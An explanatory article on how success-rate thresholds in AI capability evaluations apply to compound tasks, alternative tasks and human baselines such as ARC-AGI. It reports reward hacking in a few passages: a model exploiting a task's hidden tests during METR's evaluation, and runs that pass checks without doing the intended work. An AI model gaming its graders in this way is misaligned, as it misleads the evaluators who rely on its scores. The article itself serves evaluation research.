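# Success-rate thresholds in AI capability evaluations: what they say about combined tasks and tasks with alternatives

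## What it means to say that a system succeeds at a task above a threshold

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system a task and checks the result, usually more than once, because current systems may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. Published results often include a success rate, such as repairing bugs "at 80% reliability" or finishing some kind of work "more than half the time". Buyers use these results to choose between products, while developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system could help with, say, a cyberattack.

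Task A is to repair a bug in a program, and task B is to write a test that detects the bug, meaning a short piece of code that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. The claim that a system does A at 80% means that a particular system, in a particular setup, meets a particular criterion of success at A with a probability of at least 0.8. A run is one attempt by one system at one task, which the evaluator scores as success or failure. The success rate, p, is the probability that a run succeeds under the stated conditions. The threshold, t, is 80% here, so the claim is that p ≥ t.

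### The parts of the claim

The system under test includes a language model and everything added to it so that it can do the task. The model takes a list of text fragments, called tokens, and gives a score to every token that could come next. To repair a bug with it, someone must add a rule for picking tokens from the scores, a prompt, tools for reading files and running code, and a limit on how long the work may go on. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, calls the software that supplies the tools and manages the loop of calls to the model a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its staff choose a scaffold using a small set of development tasks, then launch six independent runs at each task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. A different scaffold or a larger token limit can give the same model a different success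 rate.

The boundary between the model and the setup is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest counting a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation of that model. They assign anything evaluators vary, such as the prompt, to the "background conditions".

The criterion of success can matter as much as the setup. For A, the criterion might be that the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests, and a system could meet it without a real repair by finding the tests and writing code that satisfies only them. METR encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case packed exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work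 by a human expert, at which a fitted curve gives a chosen success rate. With cheating attempts scored as failures, METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours. With the same attempts scored as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. The three estimates differ only in how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

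Evaluators don't observe a system's true success rate, but estimate it from the share of successes in a finite number of runs. In six independent runs at A, a system with a true success rate of exactly 80% will succeed four or fewer times about 34% of the time, and so appear to miss the 80% threshold even though it meets it. A system with a true rate of only 60% will succeed five or six times about 23% of the time, and so appear to meet the threshold.

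More runs reduce this kind of error, but not every kind. Classical test theory, a statistical model of human exams, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that AI systems violate this assumption because the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context all shift performance systematically. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to the input that kept its meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21%. An evaluator who runs A a thousand times with one prompt will measure the success rate for that prompt very precisely, but the rate may be quite different for a user who words the request differently.

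The word "task" is also ambiguous. "Repair a bug" may refer to one bug in one program or to a whole class of bugs. For a class, an 80% success rate can mean that the system repairs each bug in four runs out of five, or that it always repairs four bugs out of five and never repairs the fifth. Most real results lie between the two. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5, with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, had mixed results on around a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at another third and always failed at the rest. Users can often get past a failure that varies from run to run by trying again, but retrying will not help with a bug that the system never repairs.

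### When a success rate amounts to a capability

To explain when a success rate justifies saying that a model "can" do a task, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea from the philosophy of ability, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On their definition, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task across a range of test cases when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

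The word "reliably" is there to rule out cases like UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of writing anything a real language model would write in answer to a prompt. If a single success were enough, UNIFORM could repair bugs, pass the bar exam and do anything else that consists of producing text. Harding and Sharadin think very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, and this seems right. It doesn't succeed across a range of cases, so they hold that more reliable success is stronger evidence of the ability.

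They do not specify how reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability. A footnote says that the required level depends on the capability, since even one instance of some harmful behaviors, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern. That seems right as far as it goes, but it conflates two rates that one might want to keep separate: the rate at which a model counts as able to do something, and the rate at which people should start to worry. The required level also cannot be so low that any chance of success is enough, because UNIFORM would then count as having the capability. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to choose the threshold t and justify the choice.

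The clause about direction excludes coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. In Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, changing 23 to 24 should change the output of a model that is adding, but rewording the question should not. Evaluators following their protocol discard every output that fails such a test and look for reliable success among the rest.

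Discarding outputs changes the denominator of the success rate, which can change whether a system passes the threshold. Suppose a system makes 100 runs at A, refuses the request in 50 of them, and repairs the bug in 45 of the others. Its success rate is 45% over all runs and 90% over the runs in which it tried, so it passes a threshold of 80% only if the refusals are discarded. Someone who wants bugs repaired should use the rate over all runs. Someone who wants to know whether a model could write malware has more reason to use the rate that excludes refusals, because another user may find a prompt that stops them. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that, for most capabilities, training a model to refuse makes it try less often but leaves the capability in place.

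The protocol can exclude data needed for a precise estimate, as the GPT-5.6 Sol figures illustrate. An output that exploits the scoring is arguably not directed at the task, so the protocol would exclude it. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it got an estimate of 71 hours with a very wide interval, and several of the informative long tasks had no data left. Harding and Sharadin themselves warn against claiming that a model has an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of cases.

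Their definition also makes it much easier to establish a capability than to rule one out. One setup in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it can do A, but the claim that it cannot do A covers every setup, including those nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt. A low success rate in one setup is evidence that the system fell short in that setup, and a broader conclusion requires an argument that the evaluators searched hard for better setups.

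### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, agree that a capability concerns what a system would do rather than what it has done, but they propose a different way to measure it. They class capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. We measure fragility by varying the force and finding where the glass breaks, not by hitting glasses in assorted ways and averaging the breakages. For an AI system, the corresponding quantity is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the properties of the system, θ. In arithmetic, π might include the number of digits. Measuring the capability means choosing such features in advance, varying them, and mapping how the probability of success changes.

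An average score gives no such map. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, into a cup of tea, counting five positive reactions, and announcing that the tea's temperature is 62.5%. The number goes up when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be in reach.

The two accounts differ in several ways. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system either has a capability or lacks it once someone has fixed a level of reliability. On the dispositional account, the capability itself comes in degrees, and a threshold only marks a point on a curve, such as the number of digits beyond which the success rate drops below 80%. Harding and Sharadin deal with refusals by counting only attempts, which excludes willingness, while Voudouris and colleagues treat willingness as a propensity,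 a second kind of disposition that varies with incentives instead of difficulty. Harding and Sharadin also search for the most favourable background conditions, whereas Voudouris and colleagues ask the evaluator to name the exact system first (the bare model, or the model with its filters and tools) and to treat each combination as having its own dispositions.

The dispositional account is more informative but harder to satisfy. Its proponents concede that there is no mature theory of what makes a problem difficult for a language model. METR's human working time is a reasonable candidate for π because it does not depend on how AI systems perform. But such candidates can fail. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs with prices attached, although price ought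 to track the hours an engineer needs. Nobody has a settled scale of bug difficulty for A, so a claim about A at 80% will usually be a claim about some collection of bugs, and the report has to describe that collection.

### Why thresholds differ

Neither account sets the threshold, so evaluators choose one to suit what they want to find out. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80%. It is mainly interested in the trend over several years, and a middling threshold works well for that because the horizon can be estimated from a modest number of tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect system would score 98%, and the measured 99% horizon of every model would be zero.

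*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, uses a 10% success rate as an example threshold. Irregular sorts its tests by difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and finds the level where the curve crosses the threshold. The company acknowledges that the threshold determines what counts as a reasonable ability. A low threshold makes sense when the concern is an attacker who can easily keep trying. At a 10% success rate, ten independent runs include at least one success about 65% of the time.

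At the other end, METR notes that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check may need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. Whether task A is one of these depends on how easily its repairs can be checked. If there is a trustworthy test for the bug, a failed repair requires little more than another run, and a success rate of 80% may be enough. Without such a test, somebody has to inspect every repair, including the four in five that are correct. A system with a success rate of 0.3 at A has the capability under a 10% threshold but not under a 50% threshold, so two reports may reach different conclusions about whether it "can repair bugs" even if they record the same result for every run.

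### Tasks made of other tasks

Evaluators often care about tasks A and B together, as components of a larger task. A compound task counts as done only if every component is done in the same run. If the task is to repair a bug and write a test that detects it, a run that produces a good repair and a useless test fails. The components of a disjunctive task are alternatives, and the task counts as done if at least one of them is done. The same run would pass if the task were to repair the bug or write the test.

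Psychometrics makes a similar distinction. Jo and Wilson describe models of examinations in which a question requires all of a set of skills, and others in which any one of the skills is enough. The skills in those models are hidden, though, and an examinee who has mastered all of them can still answer incorrectly, whereas an evaluator can score A and B directly.

What counts as one task is also debatable. METR uses the word only for coherent work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Repairing a bug and writing its test are more closely connected, since both depend on finding out what is wrong. But the compound task still has its own setup, with one prompt asking for both and one token limit covering both. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only some set of background conditions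 for each capability, and the conditions under which a model reliably repairs the bug may differ from those under which it reliably writes the test.

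## How one sentence about two tasks can carry five different claims

Suppose an evaluator gives a system both example tasks at once, repairing a bug (A) and writing a test that detects it (B), and makes 100 runs. For each run, the evaluator records separate scores for the repair and the test. The evaluation report then says that the system "reaches 80% on bug repair and test writing". That sentence could mean at least five different things.

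On the joint reading, the system both repairs the bug and writes a working test in at least 80% of runs. On the each-task reading, each task succeeds in at least 80% of runs, though not necessarily the same runs. On the pooled reading, the average of the two success rates is at least 80%. On the some-task reading, at least one of the two tasks has a success rate of at least 80%. On the either-outcome reading, at least 80% of runs produce a good repair, a working test, or both.

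In the table, P(A) is the probability that the repair succeeds in a run, P(B) is the probability that the test does, and t is the threshold.

| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Joint | P(A and B) ≥ t |
| Each-task | P(A) ≥ t and P(B) ≥ t |
| Pooled | [P(A) + P(B)] / 2 ≥ t |
| Some-task | P(A) ≥ t or P(B) ≥ t |
| Either-outcome | P(A or B) ≥ t |

Which reading someone needs depends on how they will use the system. A team that accepts a repair only when it comes with a working test needs the joint reading. A team that asks for repairs on some days and tests on others needs the each-task reading. A manager who counts finished jobs from an even mix of the two can use the pooled reading. The some-task reading helps someone who will use the system only for whichever task it does well, provided the report identifies that task. The either-outcome reading suits anyone who would be equally happy with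 a repair or a test.

### From the strongest reading to the weakest

As long as all the rates come from the same runs, each reading in the table implies the one below it:

- Joint implies each-task, because every run in which both tasks succeed is a run in which A succeeds and a run in which B succeeds.
- Each-task implies pooled, because the average of two rates is at least as high as the lower one.
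- Pooled implies some-task, because the higher of two rates is at least as high as their average.
- Some-task implies either-outcome, because every run in which the better task succeeds is a run in which at least one task succeeds.

In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ min{P(A), P(B)} ≤ [P(A) + P(B)] / 2 ≤ max{P(A), P(B)} ≤ P(A or B). If one of these quantities is at least t, so is everything to its right. This holds for any threshold and any number of tasks, whether or not success at one task makes success at another more likely. It also holds for the observed shares in a finite set of runs, since the argument only requires counting runs.

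With two tasks, the pooled rate is exactly halfway between the joint rate and the either-outcome rate, because P(A) + P(B) and P(A and B) + P(A or B) both count runs with two successes twice and runs with one success once. A system that tends to do both tasks or neither can therefore have the same pooled score as a system that usually does just one of them.

The order of strength reverses when an evaluator denies the claims. If fewer than 80% of runs produce even one success, all five claims are false. An evaluator who reports only that a system does not do A and B together at 80% has said rather little, because the other four claims may still be true. The system may, for example, do each task at 85%.

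### Why no step reverses at 80%

Four imaginary systems show that none of the implications holds in reverse. The table gives full results for two of them, from 100 runs each.

| Result of the run | System with A at 85%, B at 85% | System with A at 55%, B at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 72 | 20 |
| Only the repair succeeds | 13 | 35 |
| Only the test succeeds | 13 | 30 |
| Neither succeeds | 2 | 15 |

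The system with 85% on each task satisfies the each-task reading but not the joint reading, because it completes both tasks in only 72 runs. We would expect about this joint rate if the two outcomes were independent, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 72%.

A system that repairs the bug in 95% of runs and writes a working test in 70% has an average success rate of 82.5%. That average is above the threshold, so the claim is true on the pooled reading, but it is false on the each-task reading because the rate for writing tests is below the threshold. Someone who uses this system to write tests will get one that doesn't work three times in ten.

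With A at 85% and B at 40%, the some-task reading holds, but the pooled reading fails because the average is 62.5%. A four-way table is unnecessary for this system and for the one with 95% and 70%, because the joint rate cannot exceed the lower of the two rates and the either-outcome rate cannot fall below the higher one, however the successes overlap.

The system with success rates of 55% and 50% satisfies only the either-outcome reading. Both rates are well below the threshold, yet 85 of the 100 runs contain at least one success. Independent outcomes would give 77.5%, so the system must succeed at one task somewhat more often when it fails at the other. This could happen if it spends most of its token limit on whichever task it starts with.

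At the other extreme, a system might succeed at both tasks in 80 runs and fail at both in the other 20. All five quantities are then 80%. They differ only if the system succeeds at one task and fails at the other in some runs.

### When the rates come from separate tests

The proofs assume that the success rates for A and B come from the same runs. Evaluators often test components separately, in which case the chain can fail at either end.

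Suppose the system repairs the bug in 75% of runs when the prompt asks only for a repair, and writes a working test in 78% of runs when the prompt asks only for a test. When the prompt asks for both, the system writes the test first, uses it to find the bug, and succeeds at both tasks in 82% of runs. The joint claim is true at 80%, even though both separately measured rates are below 80%. These results are consistent because the 75% was measured with a prompt that asked only for a repair, and the repair succeeded in at least 82% of the combined runs.

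The some-task claim can also be true when the either-outcome claim is false. A system that repairs the bug in 85% of runs when that is its only task may do worse when it must also write a test within the same token limit. If only 75% of the combined runs succeed at one or both tasks, the either-outcome claim is false, although the 85% repair rate in the separate runs still makes the some-task claim true.

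Discarding runs can have the same effect even when there is only one batch. Suppose that in 100 combined runs, the system attempts only the repair in 50 and succeeds in 45, and attempts only the test in the other 50 and succeeds in 20. An evaluator who scores each task only over the runs that attempted it will report 90% for the repair (A) and 40% for the test (B). Yet only 65 of the 100 runs contain a success. The some-task claim seems to hold at 80% while the weaker either-outcome claim fails, because the 90% is out of 50 runs and the 65% is out of all 100.

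Chance alone can also break the order if the rates come from separate batches, since each batch gives its own estimate. The simplest way to avoid all these problems is to score both outcomes in every combined run and calculate all the rates from those scores.

### "Every", "some" and the human baseline of ARC-AGI-2

The words "every" and "some" work like longer versions of "and" and "or". Succeeding at every task in a set means succeeding at A and B and C, and so on, while succeeding at some task means succeeding at A or B or C, and so on. When a claim uses both words, their order matters. If every task has some person who solved it, it doesn't follow that some person solved every task.

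The ARC-AGI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) show how easily this gets lost. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, summarised its study of the second version in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) under the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". Below the heading, it explained that every task was solved by at least two people in two attempts or fewer, and that about nine or ten people tried each task on average. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) gave two human scores in the same table: 100% for a "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the panel's average.

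The 100% follows from how the designers chose the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tested 407 people on a larger pool of tasks and kept a task only if at least two of them solved it. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, and at that stage solving one grid was enough. Two testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets. A rule like this can let through tasks that most people fail. If one person in five can solve a task and ten people try it, at least two will succeed about 62% of the time.

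The study recorded 13,405 attempts at test grids in 515 sessions, or about 26 per session, so it also does not show that any one person can solve a whole evaluation set of 120 tasks.

The average is somewhat uncertain too. Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 75% when they aggregate by task and 66% when they aggregate over all attempts at test grids. ARC Prize's 60% is probably lower because, according to its launch table, its ARC-AGI-2 scores come from one of the harder evaluation sets, while the paper's averages seem to include easier training tasks. So even an author who clearly means the pooled reading has to say which tasks the average includes and whether tasks or attempts count equally.

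*H-ARC* (2024), an earlier study of the first ARC-AGI version, tested 946 online workers on the 400 tasks of the evaluation set. About ten people were assigned to each task, with up to three attempts per person. At least one person solved the task in 98.8% of cases, the average success rate was 64.2%, and only 22 tasks (5.5%) were solved by everyone who tried them. "People can solve these tasks" could reasonably refer to any of these three figures.

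*H-ARC* treats the 98.8% as evidence of human competence, meaning what a human can do in principle, and the 64.2% as a description of how paid online workers performed under particular conditions. It also notes that the share of tasks with at least one solver would probably rise if 1,000 people tried each task. This use of both numbers seems right. A benchmark designer has to exclude tasks that nobody can do, and a couple of solvers is good evidence that a task can be done. But the share of tasks with at least one solver doesn't measure how well a person does, because it can rise simply when more people join the panel.

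The distinction matters most when someone compares people with an AI system. A system's benchmark score is normally the share of tasks that system solves, so the corresponding human figure is the average of 60%, not the panel's 100%. AI systems also score higher as a panel. In the 2020 competition on the first ARC-AGI version, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that at least one entry solved 49% of them. They reasonably take this as a sign that nearly half of the tasks were vulnerable to brute-force search. But it would be odd to say without qualification that AI could solve 49% of the tasks in 2020, when no single entry solved more than 20%. Pass@k, the chance that a single system succeeds at least once in k runs, raises the same difficulty.

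How much a panel adds depends on how good its members are. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the first two people to test the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. Here "humans solve 100%" only slightly overstates what each person did alone.

The gap is much larger for the third version, which replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans" and explains that at least two people beat each game. Its data for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. Everyone who tried one of the games solved it, but only two of the 14 people who tried another did. The private games may well have a lower average, since *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as significantly harder for both people and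 AI.

### One prompt for all tasks or the best prompt for each

Claims about a single system have the same problem with order. "The system succeeds at every task at 80%" may mean that one prompt gets the system to 80% on every task, or that each task has some prompt, possibly a different one, that gets it to 80%.

Suppose an evaluator tries a short prompt and a detailed one. With the short prompt, the system repairs the bug in 90% of runs and writes a working test in 60%. With the detailed prompt, the rates are 65% for the repair and 90% for the test. If the evaluator reports the better result for each task, the system scores 90% on both, and the each-task reading holds. With either prompt alone, that reading fails. Even the pooled reading fails, because the averages are 75% and 77.5%.

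Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a single set of background conditions for all the test cases, but it still allows a different prompt for each task. The conditions include the prompting strategy, which can be any function that turns test cases into inputs for the model. That function can be a lookup table that uses the short prompt for repairs and the detailed prompt for tests. The two prompts then count as one strategy, so the definition doesn't distinguish between using one setup for all tasks and using the best setup for each.

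A strategy could even paste the correct repair into the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's requirement that outputs be directed at the task excludes that case. It doesn't exclude milder ones, such as a strategy that uses whichever wording happened to succeed on each bug, since the model may still make a real attempt every time.

A better restriction is to fix the strategy before the final runs and base it only on information a user would have. The strategy could be "Use the short prompt for repairs", for example, but not "Use the wording that worked on bug 17" unless the user will also be repairing bug 17.

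Picking the best prompt after seeing the results also inflates the measured success rate. Suppose five prompts each have a true success rate of 70% on A, and the evaluator makes ten independent runs with each. At least one prompt will succeed eight or more times about 91% of the time, so an evaluator who reports the best result will usually be able to claim 80%, even though every prompt's true rate is 70%. Measuring the chosen prompt again in fresh runs removes this error.

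Which claim is relevant depends on who controls the prompt. Harding and Sharadin mention products in which users choose from a fixed menu of requests and the developer's software writes the prompt. An evaluator of such a product should test the developer's prompts as they are. A skilled user who can adjust the wording for each kind of task may get the best result for each, so success rates under separately chosen prompts better indicate what that user can achieve.

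### What English wording favours

English leaves most of these choices open, though some phrasings suggest one reading. "Repairs a bug and writes a test that detects it at 80% reliability" suggests the joint reading, because "it" ties the test to the repaired bug. "Repairs bugs and writes tests at 80% reliability" sounds more like the each-task reading, because the plurals describe two kinds of work that need not be done together. "Scores 80% on repairs and tests" suggests an average. A reader could still take any of the three sentences another way. Adding "in the same run", "on each task" or "on average" makes the meaning clear. Adding "both" leaves it ambiguous, because a system that "does both at 80%" might complete the two tasks together 80% of the time or complete each one separately at that rate.

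"Or" is at least as ambiguous. Nouwen (2018), in *Free choice and distribution over disjunction*, notes that "or" readily takes wider scope than its place in the sentence suggests, so a reader can apply the rest of the sentence to each alternative separately. "The system repairs the bug or writes the test at 80%" can mean that at least one of the two happens in 80% of runs (the either-outcome reading). It can also mean that the system repairs the bug at 80% or writes the test at 80% (the some-task reading). Adding "but it is unclear which" favours the some-task reading. If the sentence uses "can", a reader may also take it to mean that the system can do each of the two, whichever is wanted (the free choice reading), though Nouwen finds this reading for variants of one ability and not for distinct abilities such as walking and talking.

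Most readers will take "the system does not reach 80% on A or B" to mean that it falls short on each task. "The system does not reach 80% on A and B" is less clear, because it could be true of a system that falls short on only one.

Plural nouns such as "humans" can leave it unclear whether a claim is about some members of a group or every member. "Humans have walked on the Moon" is true because a few people did it, whereas "humans have two legs" describes people in general and allows exceptions. "Humans can solve 100% of the tasks" could be read either way. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) write that humans reliably solve the tasks in *ARCANA*, a benchmark of grid puzzles based on real-world analogies. Yet only one of six participants solved a puzzle that they call a little far-fetched, based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. The general statement can still be true, but a reader who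 takes it to cover every puzzle will be wrong about this one.

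## Compound tasks: what the parts imply about the whole, and the whole about the parts

Evaluators often have a system's success rate on each component of a task and want to know how often it will complete all of them in one run. The component rates set limits on this combined rate, however the failures overlap, but don't determine it.

### The limits on joint success

The earlier system, which succeeded 85% of the time on both the repair (A) and the test (B), did both in 72 of 100 runs. With the same component rates, it could have done both in as many as 85 runs, since the joint rate can't exceed the lower component rate. It could have done both in as few as 70 if the 15 runs where the repair failed and the 15 where the test failed didn't overlap. Component rates of 85% therefore imply a joint rate between 70% and 85%.

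For n components with success rates p₁, …, pₙ, the same counting gives

max{0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min{p₁, …, pₙ}.

The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived these bounds explicitly in 1935, though they were already implicit in George Boole's work on logic in the 1850s. Nobody can tighten them without more information, because successes can overlap in the way each limit requires.

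The lower limit on the joint success rate drops quickly as the number of components grows. If a model completes each component in 80% of runs, the joint rate is at least 60% for two components and at least 40% for three. For five, it can be anywhere from 0 to 80%, with zero possible because each component could fail in a different fifth of the runs.

### Independent components and ordered steps

Calculating a single joint rate from the component rates requires an assumption about how the components are related. The simplest is independence, which means that success at some components doesn't change the probability of success at the others. The joint rate is then the product p₁ × … × pₙ. If each component has an 80% success rate, the joint rate is 64% for two components, 33% for five, and 11% for ten.

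For steps in a fixed order, a different formula needs no assumption at all:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Here P(B given A) is the success rate for B among the runs in which A succeeded. This conditional rate normally has to come from runs of the whole task. An evaluator who tests B separately, starting from a correct repair that someone else wrote, measures a different rate. The system's own repair may be easier or harder for it to work from, and the runs in which A succeeds tend to have easier bugs.

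The way an evaluator scores steps that a run never reaches can change the component rates a great deal. Suppose a task has ten ordered steps, any failure ends the run, and two out of 100 runs end at each step, so that 80 runs finish. There are at least three ways to report this:

- If unreached steps count as failures, the success rates decline from 98% at the first step to 80% at the last, and the joint rate equals the lowest of them.
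- If each rate covers only the runs that reached the step, all ten rates are about 98%, and the joint rate is their product.
- If the evaluator divides the failures at each step by all 100 runs, every step has a failure rate of 2%, and the joint rate is 1 minus the sum.

The same 100 runs can therefore match the upper Fréchet limit, the lower limit, or the product formula, depending on the denominator used for the per-step success rates. A reader needs to know the denominator behind "98% per step" before multiplying the rates.

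### Ten steps at 80%

For a ten-step task to reach 80% when its steps are independent and equally reliable, each step needs a success rate of about 97.8%, the tenth root of 0.8. If the steps may depend on each other in any way, the lower Fréchet bound guarantees 80% only when the ten failure rates add up to no more than 20 percentage points, so a success rate of 98% per step is enough.

| Number of steps | Rate each step needs if steps are independent | Rate per step that guarantees 80% under any dependence | Joint rate if each step is at 80% and independent |
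|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.4% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 96% | 33% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 98% | 11% |
| 50 | 99.55% | 99.6% | 0.001% |

The second and third columns are close because rare, independent failures seldom occur in the same run. Two steps that each fail 2% of the time will both fail in only 0.04% of runs. At this level of reliability, independence is nearly the worst case, so assuming it can make the estimate only slightly too optimistic, provided the step rates are accurate within the whole task.

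Ignoring the overlap between failures can easily make the estimate too pessimistic. If the same runs fail at every step, ten steps at 80% give a joint rate of 80%. A joint rate of 80% therefore requires at least 80% on each step, and 98% on each step guarantees it. Between those rates, the result depends on how much the failures overlap. With ten steps at 90%, for example, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

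The steps don't have to be equally reliable either. If one step succeeds 89% of the time and the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, the failure rates also add up to 20 percentage points, so the whole task succeeds at least 80% of the time.

### What moves the true figure

Shared causes of failure usually push the joint rate above the product of the steps' success rates. The same model carries out every step, and if it misunderstands the program, it may get both the repair and the test wrong. Differences in difficulty between jobs have the same effect. Suppose half the jobs are easy, with a success rate of 95% at each of ten steps, and half are hard, with 65% at each step. Every step averages 80%, and multiplying the averages gives about 11%. But if the steps are independent within each kind of job, the system finishes about 60% of the easy jobs and 1% of the hard ones, for a joint rate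 of about 31%.

Competition between steps for a shared token limit can push the joint rate below the product.

If one step of a compound task fails, the whole task fails unless the system goes back and fixes that step, so any further damage the step does makes no difference to the joint rate. Errors carried forward lower the joint rate when the step's own criterion misses them. For example, a repair might pass its hidden tests but leave a misleading comment about what caused the bug, and the system might then write a test for the wrong cause. An evaluator who measured B on a clean program would miss this problem.

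Long tasks offer more opportunities for such trouble. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody could list the steps of that task in advance, let alone measure a success rate for each.

Noticing and repairing mistakes can outweigh all of this. Suppose the system's first attempt at each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, it recognises every failure, and each retry has an independent 80% chance of success. Allowing one retry per step raises the success rate from 80% to 96% for each step and from 11% to 66% for the whole task. Allowing a second raises these rates to 99.2% and 92%. If the system notices only half of its failures, one retry raises them to only 88% and 28%. Even these rates are too high if the system always fails at some steps.

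A joint rate of 92% is consistent with the rule that the whole can't be more reliable than its weakest part. The rule applies to the chance that each step has succeeded by the end of the run, which is 99.2% with retries, not to the 80% chance that it succeeds on the first attempt.

### Series systems and agents that can retry

In reliability engineering, a series system is one that works only if every component works. The standard example is an old string of Christmas lights, in which one dead bulb puts out all the others. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities, so adding a component that can fail lowers it.

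The series model fits an agent that makes one pass through a fixed list of steps. If the developer's software passes whatever repair the model produces straight into a second prompt asking for a test, the arrangement is close to a series system. Multiplying the two success rates may still give the wrong overall rate, because one model does both jobs and its failures are unlikely to be independent.

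The series model no longer fits once the agent can run its own code and go back to earlier steps. The agent may then retry a step, do the steps in another order, or find a route that avoids one of them. Adding a step can even raise the success rate, which is impossible in a series system. For example, the agent may use a test it wrote to find the bug.

Engineers have other models for systems with repair, spare parts and common causes of failure, and these fit agents more closely. But they need data that component success rates don't include, such as how often the agent notices a failure and how often a second attempt works after the first has failed.

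When a person notices the failures, the work each intervention takes also matters. METR warns that halving the number of human interventions probably won't halve the human labour, because the remaining failures will tend to be more complex.

### From the whole back to the parts

The joint reading implies the each-task reading when an evaluator scores both components in every run. But many evaluators score only the final product, and success then shows that the system can do a part only if it couldn't have succeeded without doing that part. Suppose the task is to get a program working, and the evaluator wants to conclude that the system can repair the bug. The system may instead have replaced the faulty module with a library, or written code that produces the outputs needed to pass the final check.

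If the evaluator can count the runs that succeeded by bypassing the part, subtracting their share of all runs from the success rate for the whole still gives a minimum success rate for the part. For example, if 85% of all runs succeeded and 10% of all runs succeeded without repairing the bug, the system repaired the bug in at least 75% of runs.

METR looks for one kind of bypass, the reward hack, in which a run scores well without doing the intended work. Its staff use language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag possible cases, which several human reviewers then check. But a legitimate shortcut isn't a reward hack. A system that replaces the faulty module with a well-tested library has done what the user wanted, and the run should count as a success, even though it gives no evidence about whether the system can repair bugs. An evaluator who wants to measure one part of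 a task therefore has to check whether the system actually did that part.

Even when the whole task required the part and the system did it, that success is evidence only about the conditions inside the whole task. By the time the system writes the test, it may have read the program, run it and watched it fail. A user who pastes in one function and asks for a test provides none of that. Success inside the whole task can still support a capability claim in Harding and Sharadin's sense, provided the runs cover a reasonable range of bugs, but it doesn't give a success rate for the part on its own.

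Falling below a threshold on the whole task supports even weaker conclusions about its parts. A system that finishes a ten-step task 40% of the time might succeed at each step 91% of the time, or it might be nearly perfect at nine steps and fail at the tenth in six runs out of ten. If the success rate on the whole task is below 80%, it follows only that the success rate on at least one of the ten steps is below 98% in those runs.

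### Compound tasks and batches

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could share the work. It treats a needle-in-a-haystack search through 10 million words the same way. The thousandth problem is no harder than the first, so a long list of problems doesn't test whether a system can keep a long piece of work coherent.

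Whether a job is compound is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as success. A system with an 80% success rate on the 1,000 mathematics problems will solve about 800 of them, and for most purposes those 800 answers are useful even if the rest are wrong. But suppose a company has to convert 1,000 payroll records and can't pay anyone until all of them are right. Each record takes the same few minutes, and the company could split the work any way it likes, but the job is compound because a single wrong record makes the whole job fail. If errors are independent, the system needs a success rate of about 99.98% per record to have an 80% chance of getting every record right.

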